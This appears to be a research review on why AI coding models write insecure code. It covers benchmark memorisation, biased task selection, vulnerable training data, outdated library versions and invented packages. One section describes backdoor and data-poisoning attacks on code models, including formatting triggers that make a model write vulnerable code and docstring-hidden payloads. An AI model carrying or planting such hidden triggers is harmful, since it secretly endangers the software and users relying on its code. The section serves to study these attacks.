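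Other cases are less clear. Compagna (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that 12 of Fable 5.1's 17 removed solutions followed the structure of the known fix but implemented it differently. Automated checks flag suspicious solutions, and a language model then judges each one, so the number of removals depends partly on that model's judgement.

Fable 5.1 also produced fixes that show no sign of recall. An old version of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, let anyone on the network read its error log. Fable 5.1 read the code that served the log, found that this code bypassed the login check, and wrote a version that required a login. Its fix differed considerably from the official one.

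Compagna acknowledges that reproducing a memorized fix is fine in ordinary programming. A user who asks for a well-known function still gets secure code. But new software has no published fix to memorize, so a rate that includes memorized fixes probably overstates how secure a model's code will be there.

A model can also reproduce a vulnerability from memory, because it may have trained on older, vulnerable copies of a project's code as well as the repaired version. Endor Labs compares solutions with the known fix, so it would count a solution recalled from the vulnerable version as just another failure. Its figures therefore show how often memory helped, but not how often it led models to reproduce the vulnerability.

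### How removals affect the score

Endor Labs counts a remembered fix as a failure. A tester could also count it as a success, or leave the task out altogether. Compagna gives the first two rates for three models. The third can be estimated from the number of working solutions that disappeared:

| Secure pass rate if remembered fixes are | Successes | Failures | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% | about 40% |
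| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% | about 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 31.8% | 19.6% | about 23% |

When Endor Labs removed remembered solutions, the number of tasks for which Opus 5 had functional solutions fell from 165 to 132, which excludes about 33 tasks. Of the 146 tasks not excluded, 58 (40%) had secure solutions.

The order of the top two models depends on how remembered fixes are scored. Opus 5 leads if they count as successes, Fable 5.1 leads if they count as failures, and the two are level if those tasks are left out. Counting them as failures assumes that a model that remembered a fix could not have worked it out. That is probably false for some tasks, so this method tends to understate ability.

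The choice matters most for Fable 5.2. Endor Labs describes it as no more secure than Fable 5.1, giving both a rate of 36.9%. In September it had given Fable 5.1 37.4%, a difference of one task. If the November run used the same 179 tasks, Fable 5.2 had 66 secure solutions left. At most 21 of the removed solutions can belong to the over-strict tasks, so between 42 and 63 must belong to scored tasks. Leaving those 42 to 63 out gives a secure rate between 48% and 57%, compared with about 40% for Fable 5.1.

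So Fable 5.2 may well be better at writing secure code than the headline suggests. But the remaining tasks differ between the two models, and the ones that Fable 5.2 didn't remember could be easier than average. Comparing the models only on tasks that neither remembered would be fairer.

### Returning to the moment of the mistake

SusVibes gives the model the project as it was just before the vulnerability was fixed, which may be years after the programmer introduced it. By then the rest of the project has changed, so the model works with different surrounding code than the programmer did.

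*SecureVibeBench* (2025) goes back to the commit that introduced each vulnerability. It gives the agent the version before that commit and the requirement the programmer was trying to meet. To find the right commit, the researchers run a proof of vulnerability, a test that triggers the flaw. The test must succeed on the suspected commit and fail on both the version before it and the later repair. This check and other quality rules reduced 4,993 vulnerabilities to 105 tasks.

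In the benchmark's first version, then called SecureAgentBench, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, producing correct and secure code for 15.2% of the tasks. That is close to the SusVibes results for models of the same period, although the two benchmarks use different tasks and different methods of finding them.

Vechev (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, reports that agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the project already contained similar flaws. In 20 pairs of tasks from C and C++ projects, the rate of vulnerable code differed by an average of 35.4% between secure and insecure surrounding code. When the agents had to explain their choices, they usually pointed to other code in the project, so a flaw can return even if the model didn't learn it from training data.

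### Tasks that people got wrong

These benchmarks include only tasks that a programmer once got wrong. This selection makes the results easy to misread, as a small example shows.

Suppose a company needs 100 features. Ninety are easy, and a programmer has a 5% chance of writing a vulnerability in each. The other ten are hard, and the chance is 50% for each. A programmer who writes all 100 can expect 4.5 vulnerabilities in the easy features and 5 in the hard ones. Someone then finds all the vulnerabilities and turns them into a benchmark.

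Now a second, equally skilled programmer attempts only those tasks. We expect this programmer to fail 4.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.5, or about 2.7, of the 9.5 tasks, which is 29%. In general, if q is the chance of a mistake on a feature, the second programmer's expected failure rate is E[q²]/E[q], where E means the average over all features. This is higher than the true average E[q] whenever some features are harder than others.

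The second programmer's 29% is three times the normal rate of 9.5% because hard features are overrepresented. It is also far below the first programmer's 100%, although the two are equally good. We therefore can't tell from Copilot's 33% in the study by Asare and colleagues whether it is better than the human programmers, worse or the same.

Similarly, the SusVibes finding that 79% of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions failed the security tests doesn't mean that 79% of the features the model writes have vulnerabilities. Results for injection, the family of weaknesses that includes SQL injection and cross-site scripting, show how much the choice of tasks matters. Models pass about 84% of Veracode's SQL injection tasks, but in April the 13 combinations in Compagna's report averaged only 5.9% on SusVibes's 70 injection tasks. The SusVibes tasks cover more kinds of injection and require working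 code, and a programmer had already written vulnerable code for each one.

To compare models fairly with people, researchers would need to give the same requests to programmers who had never seen the fixes. Neither Asare and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues did this. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all the models are tested on the same selected cases, provided the testers handle memorized fixes sensibly.

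Choosing tasks based on past human mistakes can also make models look better than they are. Such a benchmark leaves out features that people reliably get right, even if models often get them wrong. Each task's security tests cover the flaw that a human once wrote, so code that avoids that flaw can pass even if it contains a vulnerability that no programmer on the project ever introduced.

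## Does the insecurity come from the training data?

To show that training data causes a model's flaws, researchers have to change the data and see whether the output changes. Most of the evidence shows only that public code contains known flaws, or that models make similar mistakes.

### Known flaws in a training collection

Companies rarely publish the training data for their commercial models, so researchers study open collections. One of these, The Stack v2, contains more than three billion files in over 600 programming and markup languages. BigCode, an open research collaboration, compiled it to train code models such as StarCoder2.

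Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, searched the collection for files that someone had later repaired. Git, the system in which most public projects keep their history, calculates an identifier for each version of a file from its contents, so identical files have the same identifier wherever they are. The researchers looked up these identifiers in World of Code, an archive of nearly all public projects, and found the commits that had replaced each version with a newer one. If a commit's message contained a CVE number, they counted the old version as vulnerable.

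The most heavily filtered edition of the collection has about 87 million distinct files. Of these, 19,944 were versions that programmers later changed in commits mentioning a total of 6,947 different CVEs. Many newer versions had been available for years when the collection came out in 2024, as the median date of the updates found was June 2020.

Old versions of files survive partly because programmers copy files from one project to another. When the original project fixes its file, the copies stay unchanged, and a dataset built from many projects includes them.

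The count could be too high, because a commit that fixes a vulnerability may also change harmless files, and the method includes those. It could also be too low, because programmers often fix a flaw without mentioning a CVE number, and most insecure code never gets one.

Even so, 19,944 files are only about one in 4,400. If training data explains failure rates as high as those in Veracode's tests, most of the influence must come from ordinary insecure code that nobody has reported. Jahanshahi and Mockus did not train a model on the collection, and they acknowledge that they are assuming such files affect a model's output.

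Ordinary bugs are much more common in the collection. By the researchers' estimates, about 10% of the files in the filtered edition have a newer version, and about 14% of those, or roughly 1.3 million files, were changed by commits that look like bug fixes.

### Completing lines that once contained a bug

If models learn mistakes from old code, they should sometimes reproduce its faulty lines. Two studies tested this with ordinary bugs rather than security flaws.

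In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues used mistakes in Java code that a programmer can fix by changing one statement, such as a call to the wrong one of two similar functions. They gave each model the code leading up to the mistake and compared its continuation with both the original bug and the fix. The larger of two Codex models wrote the exact bug in 4,452 of 16,899 cases (26%) and the exact fix in 2,267 (13%). The rest matched neither, and the researchers inspected 401 of those by hand and found that about 90% were wrong. All nine models in the study wrote the bug more often than the fix.

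Programmers had fixed all of these bugs by February 2019, before OpenAI collected Codex's training data, so Codex could have learned either version. The bugs it repeated had lasted for a median of 265 commits, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fix. A bug that lasts longer probably leaves more old copies behind, which fits the idea that Codex learned it from them. But a mistake that looks natural is also hard for people to notice and easy for a model to make, even if the model never trained on that file.

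Another of the study's experiments suggests that Codex often lacked information about what the programmer wanted. The researchers automatically generated a comment from the correct code and added it near the line to be completed. Fixes rose from 2,267 to 5,149, while bugs rose only from 4,452 to 5,329. This comment revealed part of the answer, but a comment generated from the buggy code also increased fixes, to 3,880, although it raised bugs to 6,072.

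In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of memorisation. They used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java projects, and asked models to write the next line. GPT-4o exactly reproduced the buggy line in 152 cases and the corrected line in 151. In another 32 cases, its line was closer to the bug than to the fix but matched neither. So 152 of its 184 buggy lines (83%) were exact copies of the historical bug.

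For the other six models, the share ranged from 15% to 51%. The abstract gives an average of 44.44%, but the paper's figures for the seven models average about 37%.

Short lines can match by coincidence, but Guo and colleagues also tested two of the models on bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in the training data.

| Share of a model's buggy lines that match the old bug exactly | Older bugs (Defects4J) | Newer bugs (ConDefects) |
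|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 21% |
| Gemma-7B | 15% | 19% |

GPT-4o's rate fell to about the level of Gemma-7B, a small open model whose rate hardly changed. If the newer bugs were harder to match, Gemma's rate should have fallen too. GPT-4o had most likely memorised much of the older code. It had apparently memorised corrected lines as well as buggy ones, since its exact matches with the fix also fell, from 28% of tasks to 11%. On SusVibes, recent models similarly recalled published security fixes.

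Defects4J may be an extreme case. Researchers have used it so widely that its code probably appears online more often than most code, which makes memorisation more likely.

Passwords and access keys would give even clearer evidence of copying. Programmers sometimes leave real ones in public code, and Wu and colleagues list the memorisation of sensitive data among the risks of training. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible keys of 40 hexadecimal digits, so a model that outputs a real one has almost certainly memorised it. An invented password such as `admin123` in generated code is also insecure, because it is a hard-coded credential (CWE-798), but a model can write one without having memorised anyone's secret.

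### The same flaws in different programs

Models also introduce flaws into programs that don't closely match anything in their training data. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether these flaws are regular enough to predict. They had six models write web applications and scanned the code with the static analysers CodeQL and Semgrep. For each model, they built a table linking visible features, such as a login form or a file upload, to the flaws the analysers tended to find in the code behind them.

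They used the tables to predict flaws in new applications from the features alone. The predictions, about five per application, included at least one of CodeQL's findings in 69.4% of cases, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a list of the most common findings would also beat it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Semgrep after removing the three most common findings. The tables still succeeded in 63.6% of cases, compared with 18.3% for random guesses.

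An attacker with a good guess about which model wrote a website could use such a table to decide which flaws to try first. The attack might work less well in practice than in the study, because the researchers identified features from the source code, which an attacker would not have, though they checked by hand that the features were also visible to users. The findings are also only warnings from analysers. In a manual check, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were genuine insecure patterns.

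The models follow these habits only some of the time. The study's measure of how often the same flaws returned after researchers reworded a request ranged from 12% for Grok to 36% for Composer, a model from the coding company Cursor.

The researchers also applied one model's table to another model's applications. The share of Semgrep's findings that the table predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points on average, to about three quarters of what it had been. The models therefore have many of these patterns in common. This could be because they were trained on much the same public code, because web frameworks leave protections off by default, or because analysers report the same few problems everywhere. The study did not examine training data, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

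### Training on vulnerable code

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of training on real insecure code. They used CodeQL to scan six million files from the first version of The Stack and collected those it flagged as vulnerable. They removed the vulnerable function from each file and trained a model to write it back. Before and after this training, they had the model complete functions in other files and measured how often the results were vulnerable.

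| Weakness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 3.4% | 38.2% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0.5% | 2.3% |

Improper input validation means accepting data without checking that it is what the program expects. Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. The researchers could not run the test for a fourth weakness, operating system command injection (CWE-78), because they found too few examples.

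All three rates rose, which is evidence that insecure public code can make a model's output less secure. The researchers were looking for an efficient attack, so they stressed how small the increase was for some weaknesses. They attributed the small increase to the low quality of the files and the wide range of tasks the files performed.

The experiment trained the model on vulnerable functions without the secure code that would surround them in a large, ordinary training set. It also had no comparison model trained on the same amount of secure code, so some of the increase could be a side effect of further training.

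Fine-tuning a model on text that contains no code can increase the flaws in the code it writes. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on online comments. The rate of flaws in the models' code rose by 16% relative to the original rate after training on ordinary comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones, although the code worked as well as before. One of the two analysers they used, Pylint, is a general code checker, so some of these flaws may have little to do with security.

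These increases are far too small to explain the elevenfold rise in CWE-20 that Tran and colleagues found. But they mean that training data can make a model's code less secure even when the data contains no insecure code to imitate.

### Poisoning as an experiment and an attack

Data poisoning means placing crafted material in training data to change what a model later writes. Researchers can also use this attack as a controlled experiment, because they know exactly which examples they added. Many attacks aim for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

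Tran and colleagues trace the history of such attacks on code models. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues poisoned two models to recommend ECB, a weak encryption mode. ECB encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so patterns in the original remain visible. The attack was easy to notice because the models recommended ECB whenever a program used encryption.

TrojanPuzzle (Aghakhani et al., 2024) was harder to detect because it hid the vulnerable code in docstrings, the text programmers write to describe what a function does. Docstrings never run, so an analyser that checks training files for insecure code may ignore them, but a language model still trains on them.

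Tran and colleagues used formatting as the trigger in their own attack. Many programmers use a tool that automatically arranges spaces and line breaks in a standard style. The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to write vulnerable code when the surrounding code followed one of these styles and secure code otherwise. The attacker doesn't need access to another company's training data, but a victim would have to download the altered model, for example from a public model-sharing site.

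For input validation, the altered model wrote vulnerable code in 94.9% of test cases with the trigger style and 3.2% without it. The original model's rate was below 2% in both conditions. The attack was less effective for SQL injection, where the altered model's rate was 67.2% with the trigger style and 25.3% without it, compared with 10.4% and 19.1% for the original model. The altered model remained useful for normal work, scoring 80.0% on a standard programming test after the input validation attack, down from 85.4%.

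Formatting does not change what a Python program does, and the original model showed no comparable gap, so the training must have caused the difference. The trained model kept the habit even when explicitly told to avoid the weakness, and its rate for input validation was still 94.9%. Such instructions also changed little for the ordinary models in *Broken by Default*, but the similarity does not prove that ordinary flaws arise in the same way. Tran and colleagues used more than 13,000 training examples for each weakness, about half of which demonstrated the vulnerable behaviour.

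An attacker who can only publish material on the web controls a much smaller part of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, measured how much poisoned data an attack needs. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

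The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents.

The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour may be easier to teach than writing a subtle vulnerability, and Souly and colleagues do not settle whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

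The Stack v2 has far more than 250 files with known vulnerabilities, but this does not mean that those files are enough to make a model insecure. If the training data contains I insecure continuations of similar code and S secure ones, a model that fits the data well will give the insecure one a probability close to its share:

I / (I + S)

A backdoor's trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so S is zero and the probability is 1, however much other text there is. The attacker needs just enough examples for the model to learn to connect the trigger with the backdoor behavior. Database queries appear throughout ordinary code. If 250 insecure queries compete with 100,000 secure ones in similar situations, the probability of an insecure query is only about 0.25%. Ordinary insecurity therefore depends much more than a backdoor does on the proportion of insecure code in the training data.

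### Flaws that need no bad example

If models simply imitated insecure code, an insecure example in the prompt should make their output worse. Wu and colleagues tested six models on 200 functions from real C and C++ projects, with either a vulnerable or a repaired function in the prompt. The vulnerable version raised the rate of the flaw by 1.0% to 5.5%, depending on the model, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

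The study could have missed a modest effect. On average, the flaw appeared only after the vulnerable version for 47.8 functions per model, and only after the repaired version for 31.2. The net difference of about 17 functions out of 200, or 8%, is larger than the range the researchers report. They also prompted a language model to detect the flaws. In a separate experiment in the same paper, models were mediocre at finding vulnerabilities in functions from this collection, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) between 0.61 and 0.66. Random detection errors tend to hide a real difference.

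Some older models copied vulnerable code much more readily. Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) report in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* that attacks using vulnerable examples succeeded in 75% of trials with GPT-3.5-Turbo but only 10% with GPT-4. Vechev's tests of coding agents suggest that a whole project may also have more influence than one function.

Prompt experiments can't rule out an influence from training, because training adjusts the model's parameters over a huge number of examples and a prompt doesn't change them. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the baseline rate of flaws was about 45%, and repaired examples in the prompt did not lower it. The flaws must therefore come largely from something other than the prompt's examples, such as a habit learned in training or a failure to add checks that nobody requested.

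A missing check needs no insecure example at all. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that returns a report by name:

```python
def read_report(name):
    return open("reports/" + name).read()
```

This is about the shortest code that works. But a user who enters `../passwords.txt` can read a file outside the reports folder, which is a path traversal vulnerability.

A model could learn this function even from a secure program. In the original project, code in another file might reject any name that contains a slash before the name reaches `read_report`. The function is safe there, but becomes vulnerable when a model writes it for a project without that check. Removing every vulnerable program from the training data would therefore leave this function in the data.

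### What this means for each failure

The causal evidence is strongest for insecure patterns. Tran and colleagues made these patterns more common by training on real vulnerable code, and could make them appear almost every time with crafted examples. It is still unknown how much of an ordinary model's insecurity comes from vulnerable code in its training data.

The best evidence that models reproduce specific, known vulnerabilities from their training data is indirect. GPT-4o almost certainly memorised some historical bugs in well-known Java projects. Models have probably memorised some security flaws too, because training treats them like any other text. But the old vulnerabilities that Copilot repeated in the study by Asare and colleagues may be a mix of memorised flaws and new mistakes.

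Invented package names are less directly connected to the training data, because a model can't have learned the name of a nonexistent package from a program that installed it. But different models sometimes invent the same names, which suggests that they combine parts of real names in similar ways.

The connection is easiest to see for outdated functions and library versions, because old code stays in the training data after a library changes. Even when the data includes a warning about a function, the model also learns from all the older code that still uses it.

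## Do models use outdated functions and vulnerable library versions?

Libraries keep changing after a model's knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends. Old calls also stay common in public code, because programmers rarely replace calls that still work. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated calls.

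Information about safe library versions goes out of date faster than information about deprecated functions. A deprecated function usually stays deprecated, but a library version with no known vulnerabilities today may later turn out to have one, and old tutorials and project files will still list it.

### Dangerous functions and merely old ones

Some deprecated functions are a security risk. Python's `tempfile.mktemp` returns an unused file name, and the program creates the file afterwards:

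```python
path = tempfile.mktemp()
with open(path, "w") as f:
    f.write(report)
```

Between the first line and the second, another user of the same computer may be able to create a link with that name, pointing to a file that the program is allowed to change. The program then overwrites that file. A safe replacement picks the name and creates the file in one step:

```python
with tempfile.NamedTemporaryFile("w", delete=False) as f:
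    f.write(report)
```

Another example is `ssl.wrap_socket`, which encrypts a connection but doesn't check the server's certificate by default, so an attacker who intercepts the connection can pose as the server.

Other deprecations only break programs. The data library pandas removed `DataFrame.append` in version 2.0, so code that calls it stops with an error. Calls to `ssl.wrap_socket` also fail in current versions of Python, which no longer include it. Calls to `mktemp` are harder to notice because the function still works.

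### Old calls in old surroundings

Wang, Huang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries for numerical work, charts and machine learning. Some of the replacements were later deprecated too. For example, the machine learning library PyTorch replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019 and replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021, so a model may have trained on three names for the same calculation.

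The researchers found 28,125 places in public code where a programmer had called one of a pair of functions. They cut the code off just before the call and had seven models write the next line. The models are now very old, and the best known is GPT-3.5.

Most of the lines used neither function. When a line used one of the two, it was the deprecated one in 25% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. For GPT-3.5, about 5% of all lines used the deprecated function.

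The models' choice of function depended heavily on the surrounding code. Where the original programmer had used the old function, the models chose it 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 9% to 18% where the programmer had used the new one. Old and new code tend to differ in variable names and in the other functions they call, so a model can pick up the style of an older project and continue it. The models may also have trained on some of these files and memorized the next line.

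A model can keep using an old function even when its replacement is more common. In this sample, the new calls outnumbered the old ones by 19,103 to 9,022. The similarity between the old and new functions also matters. PyTorch and scikit-learn, another machine learning library, had similar shares of old calls in the sample (42% and 45%), but the models chose the deprecated function in roughly 50% to 70% of cases for PyTorch and less than about 20% for scikit-learn. Many PyTorch functions had only moved to a new location, and the code around them looked much the same as before.

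Wang, Huang and colleagues tried two repairs on cases where a model had used the old function but the programmer had used the new one. The first deletes the old function name and everything after it, inserts the new name, and lets the model finish the line. This produced a call to the new function in 85% to more than 99% of cases. Only 31% to 48% of the repaired lines matched the programmer's line exactly. The others often gave the new function the wrong arguments. The second repair adds a comment with an instruction to use the new function. Its success rate ranged from 26% for the smallest model to 97% for GPT-3.5.

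Both repairs need someone to keep a list of old and new functions up to date. The study doesn't show how often models write calls like `mktemp`, because none of the eight libraries deals with security.

### Writing code for a particular version

The right function depends on which version of a library a project uses. A project running a 2020 release of PyTorch needs `torch.lstsq`, because `torch.linalg.lstsq` was added later. Newer benchmarks therefore specify a library version and check whether the model's code suits it.

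*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests models on a small set of Python libraries. It has 328 problems with tests that run the code, and the best systems solved 48% to 51% of them, according to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

*LibEvoBench* (2026) compares functions that changed between library versions with functions that stayed the same. For most models, accuracy on the changing functions fell as the library version got newer, while accuracy on the stable ones hardly changed. This suggests that the errors came from missing knowledge of recent changes, not from newer libraries being harder in general. Most models also largely ignored the version specified in the task. The models had no tools in this test, so a coding agent that can read the installed library might do better.

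Deprecated functions caused only a minority of one specially adapted model's failures in *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026). The model solved 26.8% of the tasks when only current functions counted as correct, and 31.7% when deprecated ones also counted.

### Invented versions and vulnerable versions

Python projects often list their dependencies in `requirements.txt`. The line `requests==2.31.0` pins the library requests to one version, while `requests` alone lets the installer choose, usually the newest compatible release. If a model pins a version that doesn't exist, the installation fails and someone notices, but a version with a known vulnerability installs normally.

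Wang, Wu and colleagues measured how often each happens. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. In one run, the models had to write a version number in a comment beside each imported library. In the other, they wrote a requirements file. The researchers checked the versions against February 2026 data from PyPI and the public vulnerability database OSV.

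In the run with comments, 11% of the library references matched no published release. Most of these had plausible but invented version numbers. For example, three models repeatedly specified `opencv-python==4.8.0`, but the real releases have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74.

Known vulnerabilities were more common, with at least one affected version in 37% to 56% of the tasks, depending on the model. The models also often chose the same versions. Three-quarters of the version numbers they gave for the requests library were 2.31.0, one of the most frequent vulnerable versions in the study.

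These rates exaggerate how often the models chose vulnerable versions, because when a model gave no version, the researchers substituted the newest release and counted its vulnerabilities. The most frequent vulnerable version was Django 6.0.1, which appeared 400 times across all ten models. At least some of those must be substitutions, because Django 6.0.1 came out in January 2026, five months after GPT-5.4's cut-off, and the study found that GPT-5.4 never named a version newer than its cut-off. In the requirements files, GPT-5.4 pinned only 6% of its library references, yet 22% counted as vulnerable.

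GPT-5.4's result in the run with comments is more informative because the model supplied 95% of the version numbers itself. In that run, 46% of its tasks had a vulnerable version. This figure applies only to libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, since the researchers left out all others. A program with a vulnerable version may also be safe if it never uses the flawed part of the library.

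The models tended to choose versions that were already old at their cut-off dates. Half of the versions GPT-5.4 chose were at least 16 months older than its cut-off of August 2025. Across the ten models, the median gap between a version's release and the model's cut-off ranged from 9 to 31 months, although six of the cut-off dates are uncertain because the researchers got them by asking the models. The gap probably exists because a version that has been out for two years appears in many more tutorials and project files than one released last month.

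Old versions can also stop a program from running. Many older packages need `distutils`, a module that Python removed in version 3.12. On one set of tasks, the versions DeepSeek-V3.2 chose installed and passed an automatic compatibility check 91% of the time with Python 3.10, but 34% with Python 3.12.

### The security companies' figures

Two companies that sell dependency tools have published higher rates of invented versions. Endor Labs' *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025) reports that 34% of the versions coding agents imported did not exist and 49% had known vulnerabilities. Only one in five had neither problem, as Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* explains.

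Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded*, part of the company's 2026 report, tested GPT-5 on 36,870 components from real business applications. The model received each component's name and current version and had to recommend a version to use, without access to a package registry. It recommended a nonexistent version in 27.8% of cases. This happened in only 1.7% of the answers it rated high-confidence, compared with 47% of those it rated low-confidence, but fewer than 4% of its answers were rated high-confidence.

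GPT-5's figure no longer describes current models. In March 2026, Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* repeated the test with newer models, and the best of them invented only about 6% of versions. Part of the improvement came because the newest models advised keeping the current version more often, in about a third of cases, up from about 17% for earlier models.

Keeping a component's current version was often reasonable. By Sonatype's count, 93% to 95% of the components that models left unchanged had no known vulnerabilities, and some of the vulnerable ones had no safe upgrade. Sonatype still presents this caution as a hidden danger, because the most cautious models left 800 to 900 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities in place.

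### Rates in real projects

Vulnerable versions are much rarer in the changes that coding agents propose to real projects. *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for humans.

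This is consistent with the rates of 37% to 56% in the Stack Overflow test, because Singla and colleagues counted individual dependencies rather than whole tasks, included libraries that have never had a vulnerability, and ignored vulnerabilities published after the change. Agents working in a real project can also see which versions it already uses, so they don't have to recall a version number for every library.

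The gap between agents and humans was wider for repairs. Agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and removed 826, while humans introduced 659 and removed 1,975. Teams may give feature work to agents and leave security updates to people, which could explain some of the difference. For this reason, the researchers treat the human figures as context, not as a controlled comparison.

A patched version was available for 87% of the vulnerable dependencies that agents chose, so a check at the time could have prevented most of them. But 37% needed an upgrade to a new major version, compared with 13% for humans, and such upgrades often require changes to the program. In the Stack Overflow test, only 5% of the vulnerable versions had a release without known vulnerabilities in the same major series. The two studies cover different libraries, but that alone may not explain the gap.

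### Giving the model current information

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models would choose better versions with help. In the first test, they told the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. In the second, they instead supplied a specific version of each library the task needed, one without known vulnerabilities where possible. In the third, they added descriptions of functions from those versions. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version for three of the ten models.

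| Help given | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to avoid vulnerable versions | 44.0% | 54.8% | 49.9% |
| List of recommended versions | 10.9% | 15.0% | 27.6% |
| List and function descriptions | 11.6% | 16.0% | 26.6% |

The instruction made little difference, and Claude's rate rose. Most of the vulnerabilities were public before the models' training cut-offs, so the models may have been trained on reports about them. But a model can follow the instruction only if it has learned exactly which version numbers each report covers, and it can't have learned about anything published after its cut-off.

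Supplying the versions helped much more. Some vulnerable versions remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release free of known vulnerabilities. The models also added libraries that weren't on the list.

On a separate set of tasks with tests, the list also raised the share of Claude's programs that passed from 7% to 46%, mainly because the libraries now installed successfully. GPT-5.4 had few installation failures even without the list, and its pass rate fell from 49% to 47%.

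Adding function descriptions did not help further overall, raising the pass rate for four models and lowering it for six. The researchers selected the descriptions by comparing them with the wording of the question, so the selection may have left out functions that the model needed. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) cites a better result from LibEvolutionEval, a benchmark covering eight libraries, in which documentation for the right version improved the models' completions.

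A model can also look up versions itself. Sonatype gave GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, access to its own lookup service and tested it on 397 difficult components. The share of invented versions fell from 88.9% to 6.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 invented 32.0% without the service. The comparison somewhat overstates the service's benefit, because Sonatype chose many of the components because GPT-5 Nano had invented versions for them before, and it didn't give Opus the same access. But the selection alone can't explain so large a drop. GPT-5 Nano could decide whether to use the service, which may be why some invented versions remained.

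Plate and Compagna report that tools made agents' dependency choices three times safer. If this means the share of safe versions tripled from one in five, about two in five of the versions they chose were still unsafe.

A version lookup almost eliminates invented versions if the agent must use it and act on the result. Avoiding vulnerable versions also requires current vulnerability data, because even the newest release can have known flaws, as Django 6.0.1 did in February 2026.

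Checking a package registry or vulnerability database may not catch a hijacked package in time. The versions GPT-5 recommended to Sonatype included color 5.0.1 and color-string 2.1.1, which attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency. The attack happened after the model's training data ended. Until someone discovered it, a registry lookup would have confirmed that both versions existed, and a vulnerability database would have had no warning about them.

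## How often do models invent package names?

Sonatype gave GPT-5 the names of real components, so the model could only get the version wrong. A model that writes a program from scratch also has to supply the package names. Some of those packages don't exist, so attackers can register the names.

### The 2024 baseline

Most later work builds on measurements by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) in *We Have a Package for You!*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models on Python and 14 of those on JavaScript, with about 19,200 requests per model and language, and collected 576,000 code samples. Half the requests were questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

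The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) were of packages that did not exist. The invented packages had 205,474 distinct names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, had an average invention rate of 5.2%, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26% and 36%.

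These rates depend on how the researchers found the names, because code rarely states which packages it needs. A Python program loads code with an import statement, which names a module, and a module's name often differs from that of the package containing it:

```python
# installed with: pip install opencv-python
import cv2
```

The import is correct although the package isn't called cv2. Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored import statements and collected package names in three other ways:

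1. They took the names from installation commands that a model had written of its own accord, which appeared in 7% of the output.
2. They gave the model its own code back and asked which packages the code required.
3. They gave the model the original request again and asked which packages would be useful.

They then checked each name against a list of all packages on PyPI or npm on 10 January 2024, and counted it as invented if it was missing. A fake package that an attacker had already published would have counted as real, so the rates may miss some invented names.

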